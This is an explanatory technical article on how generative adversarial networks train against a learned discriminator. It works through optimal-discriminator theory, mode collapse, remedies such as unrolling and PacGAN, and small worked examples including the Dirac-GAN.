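# Generative adversarial network training as optimization against a learned judge of realism

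## How a generator learns from a discriminator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into outputs such as images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real examples and generator outputs and learns to tell the two apart. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, since each side's progress forces the other to improve.

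Most other generative models train on a formula that stays the same throughout training. *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes on deep learning theory, points out that diffusion models and large language models work this way. A GAN's generator instead trains to raise a score given by a second network, the discriminator, which is a learned judge of realism and is itself still learning what real data look like. The quality of the generator's outputs therefore depends on how well that score tracks realism while the generator trains to raise it.

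### The training loop

One round of training, in the version that Goodfellow and colleagues published, goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of random vectors $z$ from a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and pass each one through the generator $G$ to get a sample $G(z)$.
2. Draw an equally large batch of real examples from the training set.
3. Pass both batches through the discriminator $D$, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each item: its estimate of the probability that the item came from the training set.
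4. Adjust the discriminator's weights so that the real examples score higher and the generated ones lower. This is ordinary supervised classification with the labels "real" and "fake".
5. Draw fresh random vectors, generate new samples, score them, and adjust the generator's weights so that such samples would score higher. The discriminator's weights stay put during this step.

Steps 1 to 4 can run several times before step 5. Goodfellow and colleagues ran them once, which takes the least computation. They noted that training the discriminator to completion in every round would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would make it overfit.

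Real examples enter this loop in one place only, the discriminator's update. No real image ever reaches the generator. What does reach it is a gradient, which Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, write out with the chain rule. If $s(x)$ stands for whichever function of the discriminator's output the generator trains to raise, and $\theta$ for the generator's weights, then each step is

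$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\nabla_\theta G_\theta(z)^{\top}\;\nabla_x s(x)\big|_{x=G_\theta(z)}\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The second factor in the bracket is the discriminator's contribution. For a generated face it lists, pixel by pixel, whether a slightly brighter or darker value would raise the score. The first factor translates that list into changes of the generator's weights. The slope is taken at the generator's own samples and nowhere else, so the generator gets local advice about the images it already makes.

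Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, called the generator's training "a strange kind of reinforcement learning". The generator receives a reward for each sample but not the right answer. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, it also receives the gradient of the reward, and the reward function changes as the discriminator learns. Goodfellow considered it an advantage that the generator never sees the training examples directly, because this gives it little opportunity to copy them. However, the generator also cannot learn anything about the data that the discriminator has failed to learn.

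### The objective and the best possible discriminator

Write $p(x)$ for the probability (or density) of an output $x$ in the real data and $q(x)$ for its probability under the current generator. The objective from 2014 is a single quantity that the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

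The first term is large when the discriminator scores real examples near 1, and the second is large when it scores generated examples near 0. Only the second term depends on the generator.

Now hold the generator still and ask which discriminator does best. Suppose $D$ may take any value at each point independently of its values elsewhere, a freedom that no actual network has. Then each $x$ becomes a small problem of its own, namely to choose the number $y=D(x)$ that maximizes

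$$p(x)\log y + q(x)\log(1-y).$$

Setting the derivative $p(x)/y - q(x)/(1-y)$ to zero gives $p(x)(1-y)=q(x)\,y$, and therefore

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

The second derivative is negative, so this is the maximum. Rearranging the result gives $D^*/(1-D^*)=p/q$, so the odds that the ideal discriminator gives to "real" equal the ratio of the two densities. According to Goodfellow, estimating this ratio by supervised learning is what sets GANs apart from other generative models.

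Putting $D^*$ back into the objective shows what the generator minimizes against a perfect opponent:

$$V(D^*,G)=2\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q)-\log 4.$$

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences (expected log-ratios of probabilities) from $p$ to $m$ and from $q$ to $m$, where $m=(p+q)/2$. It is zero only when $p=q$, and it never exceeds $\log 2$. The generator therefore does best when it reproduces the data distribution exactly. Then $D^*(x)=\tfrac12$ everywhere, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this point if the discriminator attains its optimum in every round and the updates act directly on the distribution $q$ in small enough steps. The proof does not apply to real training, which updates the weights of two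 networks in turn.

### A world with three outputs

The formula is easier to understand in a small case where the generator has only three possible outputs, A, B and C, and is just a table of their probabilities.

| Output | Share in the real data, $p$ | Share from the generator, $q$ | Ideal score, $D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

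Output A scores 0.71 because it appears in the data two and a half times as often as the generator produces it. Output C scores 0.29 because the generator produces it more often than it appears in the data. One in five real examples is a C, and these also score 0.29.

This example also shows why a classifier can be used to measure the distance between two distributions. The Princeton chapter gives the standard lemma that the largest advantage any yes-or-no classifier can achieve between two distributions equals their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Here that distance is 0.3, and a classifier achieves it by answering "real" for A and "fake" for the rest. The GAN objective uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. $V(D^*,G)$ is about −1.253, compared with a minimum of −1.386, which corresponds to a divergence of about 0.066 out of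 a maximum of 0.693.

Suppose the generator then corrects itself and produces A, B and C in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. All three scores become 0.50. The score of A has fallen and that of C has risen, and neither output looks any different from before. (For games on a finite set of outputs like this one, *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) likewise derives an optimal discriminator with the value ½.)

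The score is therefore relative to the current generator. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the optimal discriminator as a reflection of "local density balance". Goodfellow's tutorial interprets a high score as a sign that the generator puts too little probability in that region, and a low score as a sign that it puts too much. The score is useful for training because it indicates what the generator should produce more or less of, but it is much less informative about how realistic a given picture is.

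In one case, the ideal score does behave like an absolute verdict. Add a fourth output, E, a grey smear that never occurs in the data. As long as the generator produces E, even rarely, $D^*(E)=0$. If the generator stops producing E, the formula gives 0/0 and the objective no longer determines E's score. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined at such points. Training therefore penalizes E only while it keeps appearing in the training batches.

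### The losses that people use in practice

Few GANs use the 2014 objective unchanged. Early in training, the generated samples are obviously fake, so the discriminator scores them near 0, where the generator's term $\log(1-D)$ is nearly flat with respect to the discriminator's raw output $r$. If $D$ is the logistic function of $r$, the slope has size $D$, so at a score of 0.01 the generator gets almost no signal when its samples most need improvement. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended the non-saturating loss, under which the generator maximizes $\log D(G(z))$. Its slope with respect to $r$ is $1-D$, which is 0.99 at the same score, or 99 times as large. Both losses push each sample in the same direction.

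Goodfellow was open about the fact that this loss rests on a heuristic. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out what it minimizes. Against an ideal discriminator, its gradient equals the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-2\,\mathrm{JS}(q,p).$$

In the loss that practitioners adopted, the Jensen–Shannon term has a minus sign and pushes the two distributions apart, which "Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks" describes as an apparent fault in the update. The Kullback–Leibler term heavily penalizes outputs that do not occur in the data, but barely penalizes the generator for leaving out kinds of real output. The generator therefore does not descend the Jensen–Shannon divergence under this loss.

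Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) tested how useful a very good discriminator is to the generator. They trained a DCGAN, the standard convolutional GAN of the period, for 1, 10 and 25 epochs, then froze the generator and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the 25-epoch generator, whose samples they describe as remarkably good. As the discriminator trained, the generator's gradient under the original loss shrank, in the best case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator iterations. Under the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew large and noisy, and updating the generator with it made the samples worse.

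Goodfellow argued that the discriminator can safely overpower the generator, because the density ratio is correct only when the discriminator is optimal. He recommended fixing vanishing gradients by using a loss that still gives the generator a useful gradient. The DCGAN measurements suggest that this fix was not enough. They also show that a discriminator could trivially detect fake images that looked good to the researchers. A discriminator's score measures whether a network can find a difference between real and generated images, even if people don't see that difference or care about it.

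Arjovsky and Bottou traced the problem to geometry. Real images and generated images each occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and the two surfaces hardly overlap. A perfect discriminator then exists, and its output is constant on each surface, so it gives the generator no gradient. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates this with two parallel vertical lines, one containing the data and the other, horizontally offset by $\theta$, containing the generator's outputs. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for every $\theta$ other than zero, so it also provides no gradient for bringing the lines together. The earth mover's distance, or Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Here it equals $|\theta|$, so it shrinks as the lines approach.

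To estimate that distance, a Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a function $f$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)],$$

under the restriction that $f$ may not change faster than its input moves (a Lipschitz constraint). The output of $f$ can be any number. Since nobody trains $f$ to classify, the name for it is a critic, as *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the critic five updates for each generator update and enforced the constraint by clipping every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01, which they themselves called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. In their test on two Gaussians, an ordinary discriminator saturated while the critic kept a clean slope everywhere.

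A critic's score, like a discriminator's, is relative. Adding 100 to every value of $f$ leaves the objective unchanged, so a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of real examples. Relativistic GANs build this comparison into the loss. Their discriminator, as *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes it, estimates the probability that a given real sample is more realistic than a randomly drawn generated one. Recent work still uses this design. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) builds its simplified network, R3GAN, around a regularized relativistic loss and reports results competitive with the best models of its size. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) also uses a relativistic GAN as its modern baseline, adding penalties on the steepness of the discriminator at real and generated samples.

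### Frozen and retrained judges

All of these losses compare scores at real examples and at generated samples. The generator, however, follows the slope of the score, which depends on neighbouring points that may belong to neither group. Franceschi and colleagues prove that, for a discriminator free to take any values, the usual losses do not constrain its values away from the training samples. Two discriminators that agree on every sample have the same loss, even if one's score rises towards real images and the other's towards nonsense. In practice, the network's architecture and its training by gradient descent determine the slope, and often give the generator a useful one. Franceschi and colleagues point out that researchers trained GANs successfully before Wasserstein-style constraints existed, although the Jensen–Shannon theory implies that the generator should have received no gradient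 on finite samples.

Training against a discriminator does not guarantee realistic samples. Researchers already knew in 2014 about adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to get a score from a network that a human would not give them. In the conference version of their paper, Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished these from their own method, since an adversarial example comes from optimizing one input directly, while a GAN trains a whole generator. They conceded, however, that adversarial examples were a bad sign for GAN training, because they show that a network can confidently recognize a class in an input with none of the attributes that people would look for. A generator trained to raise the discriminator's score could arrive at such inputs. Arjovsky and Bottou describe one way this can happen. If the discriminator's inputs are noisy but the generator's gradient is still computed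 at clean samples, the discriminator can ignore errors on exactly the surface where the generator optimizes, which results in a low generator loss with meaningless samples.

A judge is any learned function whose score stands for realism or quality, such as a discriminator, an image classifier, a quality metric built on a neural network, or a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an output). Any judge may have blind spots, which are differences between real and generated data that its score does not reflect. A frozen judge's weights stay fixed while something optimizes against it, whereas a retrained judge keeps receiving updates on the optimizer's newest outputs. The difference is partly one of degree, because even a GAN's discriminator is frozen during each generator step. Judges vary in how much the optimizer's outputs change before the judge is next trained on them.

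The training loop suggests that retraining the discriminator keeps its score a reliable measure of realism. If the generator produces a smear that scores 0.9, the next batch includes that smear with the label "fake", and its score falls. A frozen discriminator would keep scoring it 0.9. But retraining corrects the score only if the discriminator can represent the difference between the smear and a real image, and the correction lasts only if later updates do not undo it. A frozen discriminator may be good enough if the optimizer never reaches the unrealistic outputs that it scores highly.

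## Why generators collapse onto a few outputs

A generator can fail even if all its outputs look real. For instance, a face generator might produce the same twenty people over and over. Researchers call this mode collapse, because the generator produces only a few of the modes, or kinds of output, found in the real data. According to Goodfellow's tutorial, generators rarely collapse onto a single output, but partial collapse, such as many pictures of the same dog, is common. Looking at samples is a poor way to notice the problem. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) observe that dropping modes generally makes samples look better, because the generator can devote its whole capacity to the most typical outputs.

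### The best reply to a frozen discriminator

Freeze the discriminator and let $s(x)$ be its score for an output $x$. A generator that produces $x$ with probability $q(x)$ then earns the average score

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[s(x)]=\sum_x q(x)\,s(x)\;\le\;\max_x s(x).$$

Against a fixed discriminator, the average of the scores $s$ that a generator's outputs receive cannot exceed the highest possible score, and it equals that score only if the generator puts all its probability on top-scoring outputs. If only one output has the top score, the generator's best response is to produce it every time. The usual losses replace $s$ with an increasing function of it, such as $\log D$, which leaves the best response unchanged.

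In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, the ideal discriminator scored them 0.71, 0.50 and 0.29. If the discriminator is then frozen, the generator's current mixture averages 0.44. A perfect copy of the data would average 0.56, but a generator that collapsed to producing only A would score 0.71. Metz and colleagues conclude that in ordinary GAN training each generator update is "a partial collapse towards a delta function", where a delta function is a distribution with all its probability at one point.

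Goodfellow's tutorial explains the same problem through the order of the two optimizations. In $\min_G\max_D V$, the discriminator is re-optimized against each candidate generator, so the best generator is the one that matches the data distribution. In $\max_D\min_G V$, the generator is optimized against a fixed discriminator, and its best strategy can be to produce a single output. Gradient steps that treat the two networks alike follow neither order exactly. According to the tutorial, people use them in the hope that they will behave like the first order, but they often behave like the second.

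For A, B and C, both orders have the same value, $-\log 4$. In the swapped order, the best discriminator scores everything at ½, so every generator does equally well against it, including one that produces only A. So even a discriminator at the ideal end point of training, once frozen, does not penalize a generator for losing variety.

### Experiments that freeze the discriminator

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced the BigGAN image generator, froze the discriminator shortly before training would have broken down anyway and continued training the generator. The generator collapsed immediately, and the discriminator's loss rose above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3. When the generator was frozen instead, the discriminator remained stable and its loss slowly fell towards zero.

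*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) ran a similar test on SN-GANs, whose discriminators have a limit on how steeply their scores can change. It trained them for 200,000 generator updates on handwritten digits (MNIST) and celebrity faces (CelebA), then froze the discriminator and kept training only the generator. If the networks had reached an equilibrium, where neither can improve its own objective by changing alone, the images should have kept their quality. Instead, the generator's objective kept improving while the extra training ruined the generator.

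Both experiments are strong evidence that a GAN discriminator's score stops tracking realism soon after retraining stops. They are weaker evidence about mode collapse, since ruined images can still differ from one another.

A generator can collapse when it is trained against a fixed discriminator. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) proposes the duality gap, which measures how much the two networks could still gain if each kept training while the other stayed fixed. Computing it involves optimizing an extra generator against the fixed discriminator. In a test with eight modes, the discriminator scored each mode at 0.5 and everything else at 0, and the extra generator collapsed. Because all eight modes had equal scores, the generator could score just as well by producing only one of them.

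*On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) warns that the search for such a collapse starts from the trained networks' own weights and can get stuck there, so failing to find one would not show that the discriminator is sound. For photographic images, the claim that a generator would end on a single output rests on the averaging argument rather than on these experiments.

### Why retraining can fail to restore variety

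Suppose the generator starts producing only A, and the discriminator then retrains until it is ideal again. Output A now scores $0.5/(0.5+1)=0.33$. Outputs B and C score 1 because the generator no longer produces them, so any B or C must be real. The generator then does best by switching to B or C, and the next retraining lowers that output's score.

| The generator produces only | Ideal score of A | Ideal score of B | Ideal score of C |
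|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.23 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |

This cycle can continue forever, even though the discriminator is perfect in every round, because the ideal score contains no record of the outputs that the generator has just abandoned. (Real discriminators may also lose what they learned earlier, which *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) treats as a cause of cycling.)

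The generator cycles here because it moves too far at each step. The same discriminator would guide it towards the data if it took smaller steps. For example, if the generator shifts only a tenth of the way towards A, its probabilities become 0.28, 0.27 and 0.45, and its total variation distance to the data falls from 0.30 to 0.25. After the discriminator is retrained, A's score drops from 0.71 to 0.64.

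*On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (2017) studied GAN training in a model simple enough to analyse. The data are an equal mixture of two bell curves, the generator controls the centres of two other bell curves, and the discriminator marks two intervals of the line as "real". According to a summary in *Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?* (Aiylam, Alam and Wang, 2018), the generator always reached the right centres if the discriminator was optimal at every step. When both sides took single gradient steps, the generator sometimes succeeded, but more often its two centres merged or its gradients vanished.

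More discriminator training did not always help in that model. If one of the discriminator's intervals lies where the generator produces too many samples, gradient steps shrink the interval to zero width. It can then never widen again, and it gives the generator no gradient. *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* shows a case in which the discriminator takes many steps against a fixed generator and still does not reach the optimum. Gradient descent therefore does not always produce the optimal discriminator that the theory assumes.

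Real generators have a further difficulty because they are neural networks. The table in the A, B and C example can move some of its probability from A to B and leave the rest, but a neural network has to change the outputs themselves. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) explains why a discriminator that scores each sample separately gives poor guidance for this. A single picture of a dog contains no information about how many other pictures show the same dog. The discriminator can learn over many batches that the generator overproduces this dog, and lower the score of those pictures. But the slope of the score is the same at every identical copy, so the copies all move together. The paper describes the result as a single point that the gradients push around forever.

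On a standard test problem of eight small Gaussian clusters arranged in a ring, Metz and colleagues found that an ordinary GAN placed significant probability on only one cluster at a time and kept moving from one to the next. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) reproduced this rotation in a simplified model that represents the generator as a set of moving points. When the points moved independently, they converged to the eight clusters. When an update to one point also pulled the others along, as happens when outputs share the same network weights, the points moved on together before they could split up, and the discriminator kept adjusting to their new position.

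A generator can also stay nearly collapsed while the discriminator keeps training. *Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2022) analyses generated points near well-separated real points, using a discriminator whose score at each location depends on the real and generated points within a certain width. It proves that if more generated than real probability sits exactly on one real point, the arrangement is unstable and the generated points move away. However, several generated points can settle into a stable arrangement close around that real point, at a distance proportional to the discriminator's width, and the excess probability then remains there. The proof covers only this type of discriminator and a limited number of points per cluster.

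### Training the generator against the discriminator's next steps

Metz and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by building the discriminator's reply into the generator's loss. Before each generator update, their method simulates $K$ training steps of the discriminator and evaluates the generator against the result. If $f$ is the GAN objective, $\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ are the two networks' weights, and $\theta_D^K$ are the discriminator's weights after the simulated steps, the gradient is

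$$\frac{\mathrm{d}f_K}{\mathrm{d}\theta_G}=\frac{\partial f(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{\partial\theta_G}+\frac{\partial f(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{\partial\theta_D^K}\,\frac{\mathrm{d}\theta_D^K}{\mathrm{d}\theta_G}.$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient against a better-trained discriminator. The second term accounts for how a change in the generator would change the discriminator's training. The method is called unrolling because the computation follows the discriminator's training steps one by one.

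In the A, B and C example, the generator tries to lower an objective that starts at −1.253. If the discriminator's scores stay frozen, moving all of the generator's output to A would lower the objective to −1.88, below the −1.386 that a perfect copy of the data achieves against an ideal discriminator. Once the discriminator has retrained, the same move would instead raise the objective to −0.955. If unrolling includes this full retraining in the generator's loss, the loss no longer favors the move.

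On the ring of eight Gaussians, a GAN with ten unrolling steps quickly spread over all the clusters and converged. Metz and colleagues also ran a version that used the better-trained discriminator but left out the second term of the gradient. It performed worse, so extra discriminator training was not enough by itself on this problem.

"Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" also reports a harder test on stacked MNIST, in which each image combines three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel. A separate digit classifier identifies which of the 1,000 possible combinations appear among 25,600 generated samples. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the number of combinations rose from 31 without unrolling to 327 with ten unrolling steps. With a discriminator half the generator's size, it rose from 628 to 817.

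These gains depend on the choice of networks. Metz and colleagues report that models of a reasonable size covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling, so they used smaller ones. A single unrolling step did not reliably help, and the computation per update grows linearly with the number of steps. Goodfellow notes in his tutorial that fully optimizing the discriminator takes tens of thousands of steps, so ten unrolling steps cover only a small part of that process.

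Unrolling also affected generators trained on ordinary photographs. Metz and colleagues trained four models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, and searched each generator's inputs for the one that produced the closest match to a given training image. The model with ten unrolling steps came closest for 61% of the images, and the ordinary GAN for less than 1%. Samples from the four models looked about equally good.

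### Giving the discriminator several samples at once

Salimans and colleagues changed the discriminator's input instead. In their method, minibatch discrimination, the discriminator still outputs one score per image but also receives a measure of how similar that image is to the others in its batch. A middle layer turns each image $x_i$ into several short vectors $M_{i,b}$, and for each $b$ the network computes

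$$o(x_i)_b=\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\lVert M_{i,b}-M_{j,b}\rVert_1\big).$$

Each term is close to 1 if images $i$ and $j$ are nearly identical in that respect and close to 0 if they are very different. Real and generated images go through this layer in separate batches. If the generated images resemble each other more than real ones do, their sums are larger, and the discriminator can learn to lower their scores. The gradient for each generated image then also includes a component that reduces its similarity to the others in its batch.

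In tests on CIFAR-10, removing these features lowered the Inception Score (an automatic measure of image quality and variety) more than removing the class labels did. Progressive GAN later used a simpler version. *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) describes it as the standard deviation of each feature across the batch, averaged into one number.

*PacGAN* (2017) uses a simpler design, which joins $m$ samples, all real or all generated, into one input and trains the discriminator to classify the whole pack. Only the discriminator's first layer has to be larger. The paper compared this method with the other remedies on the ring and on stacked MNIST. The figures below give the average number of modes found, with the unrolled results taken from Metz and colleagues.

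| Method | Ring (of 8) | Stacked MNIST (of 1,000), discriminator ¼ of generator's size | Stacked MNIST, discriminator ½ of generator's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 6.3 | 79 | 488 |
| Unrolled GAN, 10 steps | no count | 327 | 817 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 4.3 | 264 | 837 |
| PacGAN, packs of 2 | 7.9 | 485 | 841 |
| PacGAN, packs of 4 | 7.8 | 667 | 820 |

With larger networks and different training settings, an ordinary GAN produced 79 of the 1,000 combinations, and PacGAN produced all of them in each of ten runs. A Wasserstein GAN produced 314, so switching to the Wasserstein loss had not removed the problem, and packs of two raised its count to 928. *PacGAN* also varied the width of the discriminator on a grid of 25 Gaussians and found no clear benefit from extra parameters, so it is unlikely that PacGAN does better merely because its discriminator is slightly larger.

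The low scores for minibatch discrimination deserve some caution because they come from a competing method's paper. On the grid of 25 Gaussians, the same implementation covered 23.8 modes, as many as PacGAN with packs of two. Goodfellow's tutorial recommends copying the original code exactly because small changes to the features greatly reduce performance. The counts can also overstate every method's coverage, since one sample in the right place is enough to count a mode as found.

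An example in which the data has four equally likely outputs shows why packs might help. Generator 1 produces three of the outputs with probability ⅓ each and never produces the fourth. Generator 2 produces all four, with probabilities ⅜, ⅜, ⅛ and ⅛. Both have a total variation distance of 0.25 from the data, so the best yes-or-no classifier of single samples has the same advantage against both.

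If the classifier instead sees two independent samples at a time, there are 16 possible ordered pairs, each with probability 1/16 in the real data. Seven of them contain the output that generator 1 never produces, so the distance for generator 1 is 7/16, or about 0.44. Generator 2 produces all 16 pairs. It overproduces only the four pairs made up of its two common outputs, each with probability 9/64 instead of 4/64, so its distance is 20/64, or about 0.31. With triples, the distances grow further apart, to 0.58 and 0.34. Packing thus penalizes a missing output more heavily than an uneven mixture. *PacGAN* proves general bounds of this kind and defines collapse as the existence of a set of outputs with probability at least $\delta$ in the data but at most $\varepsilon$ under the generator, with $\varepsilon<\delta$.

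However, the example uses total variation, which *PacGAN* chose because it is easier to analyse than the loss of an ordinary GAN. The Jensen–Shannon divergence already separates the two generators on single samples, at 0.096 for generator 1 and 0.034 for generator 2. In addition, *ComGAN* (2023) shows that the ideal discriminator for a pack is a sum of ordinary single-sample discriminators. This follows because the samples are independent, so the odds that a pair is real are

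$$\frac{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)}{q(x_1)\,q(x_2)},$$

and their logarithm is the sum of the two separate log-odds. An ideal discriminator learns nothing from a pair that it could not learn from its members. Packing must therefore help in some other way, through the heavier penalty on missing outputs or because a real network detects repetition more easily when the copies arrive side by side.

### Counting distinct outputs with the birthday paradox

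Nobody can list the kinds of face that a generator ought to produce, so counting modes does not work for most real data. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, instead estimated the number of distinct outputs from how often a generator repeats itself. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is already above one half, although there are 365 possible days. In the same way, if a generator has $N$ equally likely outputs, the chance of at least one duplicate among $M$ samples is about

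$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{M^2}{2N}\right).$$

If a generator has $N$ distinct outputs, a batch of $M$ samples is likely to contain duplicates once $M$ is around $\sqrt N$. Therefore, if batches of size $M$ contain duplicates about half the time, the generator has roughly $M^2$ distinct outputs or fewer.

Generated images are almost never identical pixel by pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. A program selected the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and people decided whether any pair showed the same image. For a DCGAN trained on CelebA, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that the DCGAN can produce fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces, while the training set has more than 200,000 images. A GAN with an additional network that maps images back to random inputs needed batches of about 1,000 to produce duplicates that often,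 which corresponds to a million faces.

Arora and Zhang tested a Stacked GAN, which produced the most realistic CIFAR-10 images at the time. Batches of only 50 car or frog images contained duplicates, which suggests the generator could produce about 2,500 distinct images of each. For aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, it took batches of 500 to find duplicates. The closest training images were clearly different from the duplicates, so the generator had not just memorized its training set.

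A duplicate can also appear because the generator produces one image too often. If it produced one image 10% of the time and spread the rest over a huge number of images, a batch of 20 would probably contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang reply that such an imbalance would itself be a failure. The test also needs sharp images, and it was inconclusive for the blurry faces produced by variational autoencoders, an older type of generative model.

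Arora and Zhang also found that the estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off. This agreed with earlier proofs that a small discriminator can miss a lack of variety, though Arora and Zhang called their test crude. *PacGAN* repeated the duplicate test on CelebA with batches of 1,024 and found a less regular pattern. An ordinary DCGAN produced duplicates in 100% of batches with the original discriminator, and in 42%, 86% and 65% with discriminators 4, 16 and 25 times that size. Packs of two reduced the share at every size, to 33%, 0%, 0% and 17%.

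Other tests from the same period also showed too little variety. Aiylam and colleagues describe experiments by Santurkar, Schmidt and Mądry, who trained image classifiers on GAN outputs instead of real photographs. Hundreds of thousands of generated images were about as useful for training as a few hundred real ones. These measurements all used generators from 2016 and 2017, so they cannot show how much variety a current GAN produces.

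## What happens when both networks are updated in turn

In the A, B and C example, the generator cycled because it jumped to its best reply each time, and smaller steps fixed this. But two networks that each follow their own gradient in small steps can still keep circling the right answer, even if both train constantly and both can represent it. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) demonstrates this with a GAN that has only two parameters.

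### A GAN with two parameters

In this example, the Dirac-GAN, every real data point is the number 0, and the generator always outputs a single number $t$. The critic is a straight line through the origin, $D(x)=sx$, and its only learnable parameter is the slope $s$. The real data always score 0, and the generator's output scores $st$. Training adjusts $t$ to raise $st$ and adjusts $s$ to lower it. It should end at $t=0$ and $s=0$, where the generator matches the data and the critic is flat, so it gives the generator no gradient.

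The derivative of $st$ is $s$ with respect to $t$, and $t$ with respect to $s$. If both parameters move at the same time with step size $h$, the updates are

$$t\leftarrow t+hs,\qquad s\leftarrow s-ht.$$

Squaring the two new values and adding them gives

$$(t+hs)^2+(s-ht)^2=(1+h^2)(t^2+s^2).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$, which is greater than 1 for any step size. At $h=0.1$ the distance grows by about 0.5% per step.

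Suppose training starts with the generator at $t=1$ and a flat critic. After 16 steps, the generator is within 0.03 of the data, but the critic's slope is −1.08, which pushes the generator past the data. After 32 steps, the generator is at −1.17, on the other side of the data and farther from it than at the start. The critic is close to its steepest just when the generator's output is almost identical to the real data. The critic's loss doesn't push the slope back toward zero at that point, because at $t=0$ every slope gives the same loss.

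These figures use the plain difference of scores, as in a Wasserstein GAN. The 2014 loss behaves the same way near the equilibrium, but the growth is only about 0.12% per step. As the step size approaches zero, the growth disappears and the path becomes a circle, on which $t^2+s^2$ is constant.

GAN training usually updates the networks in turn. If the generator moves first and the critic then responds to the new $t$, the quantity $t^2+hts+s^2$ stays constant, so the two parameters trace an ellipse forever. Mescheder and colleagues found stable cycles of this kind and no sign of convergence. The parameters still cycle with five critic updates per generator update, and at $h=0.1$ more than 400 would make them diverge. This critic has no optimal slope for any $t$ other than 0, because a steeper line always separates the generator's output from the data by a larger margin.

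How far this applies to images depends on the geometry that Arjovsky and Bottou described. Nagarajan and Kolter had already proved that if the data and the generator's outputs spread over the whole space, training converges once it is close enough to the solution. But images lie on thin surfaces, and a discriminator can keep a slope pointing away from such a surface without increasing its loss, just as the line does at 0. Circling is therefore possible in image GANs, but the Dirac-GAN cannot establish how often it is the reason they fail. Mescheder and colleagues point out that a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) fails to converge on their example, although people have used it successfully.

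### Limiting how steeply the score can change

A gradient penalty adds a cost for steepness to the critic's loss. In the Dirac-GAN the cost is $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}s^2$, where $\gamma$ sets its strength, and the critic's update becomes

$$s\leftarrow(1-h\gamma)s-ht.$$

With $\gamma=1$ and $h=0.1$, each step removes a tenth of the slope before adding the critic's response to the generator. The combined update of $t$ and $s$ is a matrix with determinant $1-h\gamma+h^2=0.91$. Its two eigenvalues are complex, each with size $\sqrt{0.91}\approx0.954$, so the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 4.6% per step on average. After 100 steps it is below 1% of its starting value, whereas without the penalty it would have grown by 64%.

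| Penalty strength $\gamma$ | Long-run change in distance per step, at $h=0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5% |
| 1 | −4.6% |
| 2 | −10% |
| 10 | −1.0% |

At $\gamma=2$ the rotation disappears. A much stronger penalty slows training again, because the critic becomes so flat that it hardly moves the generator.

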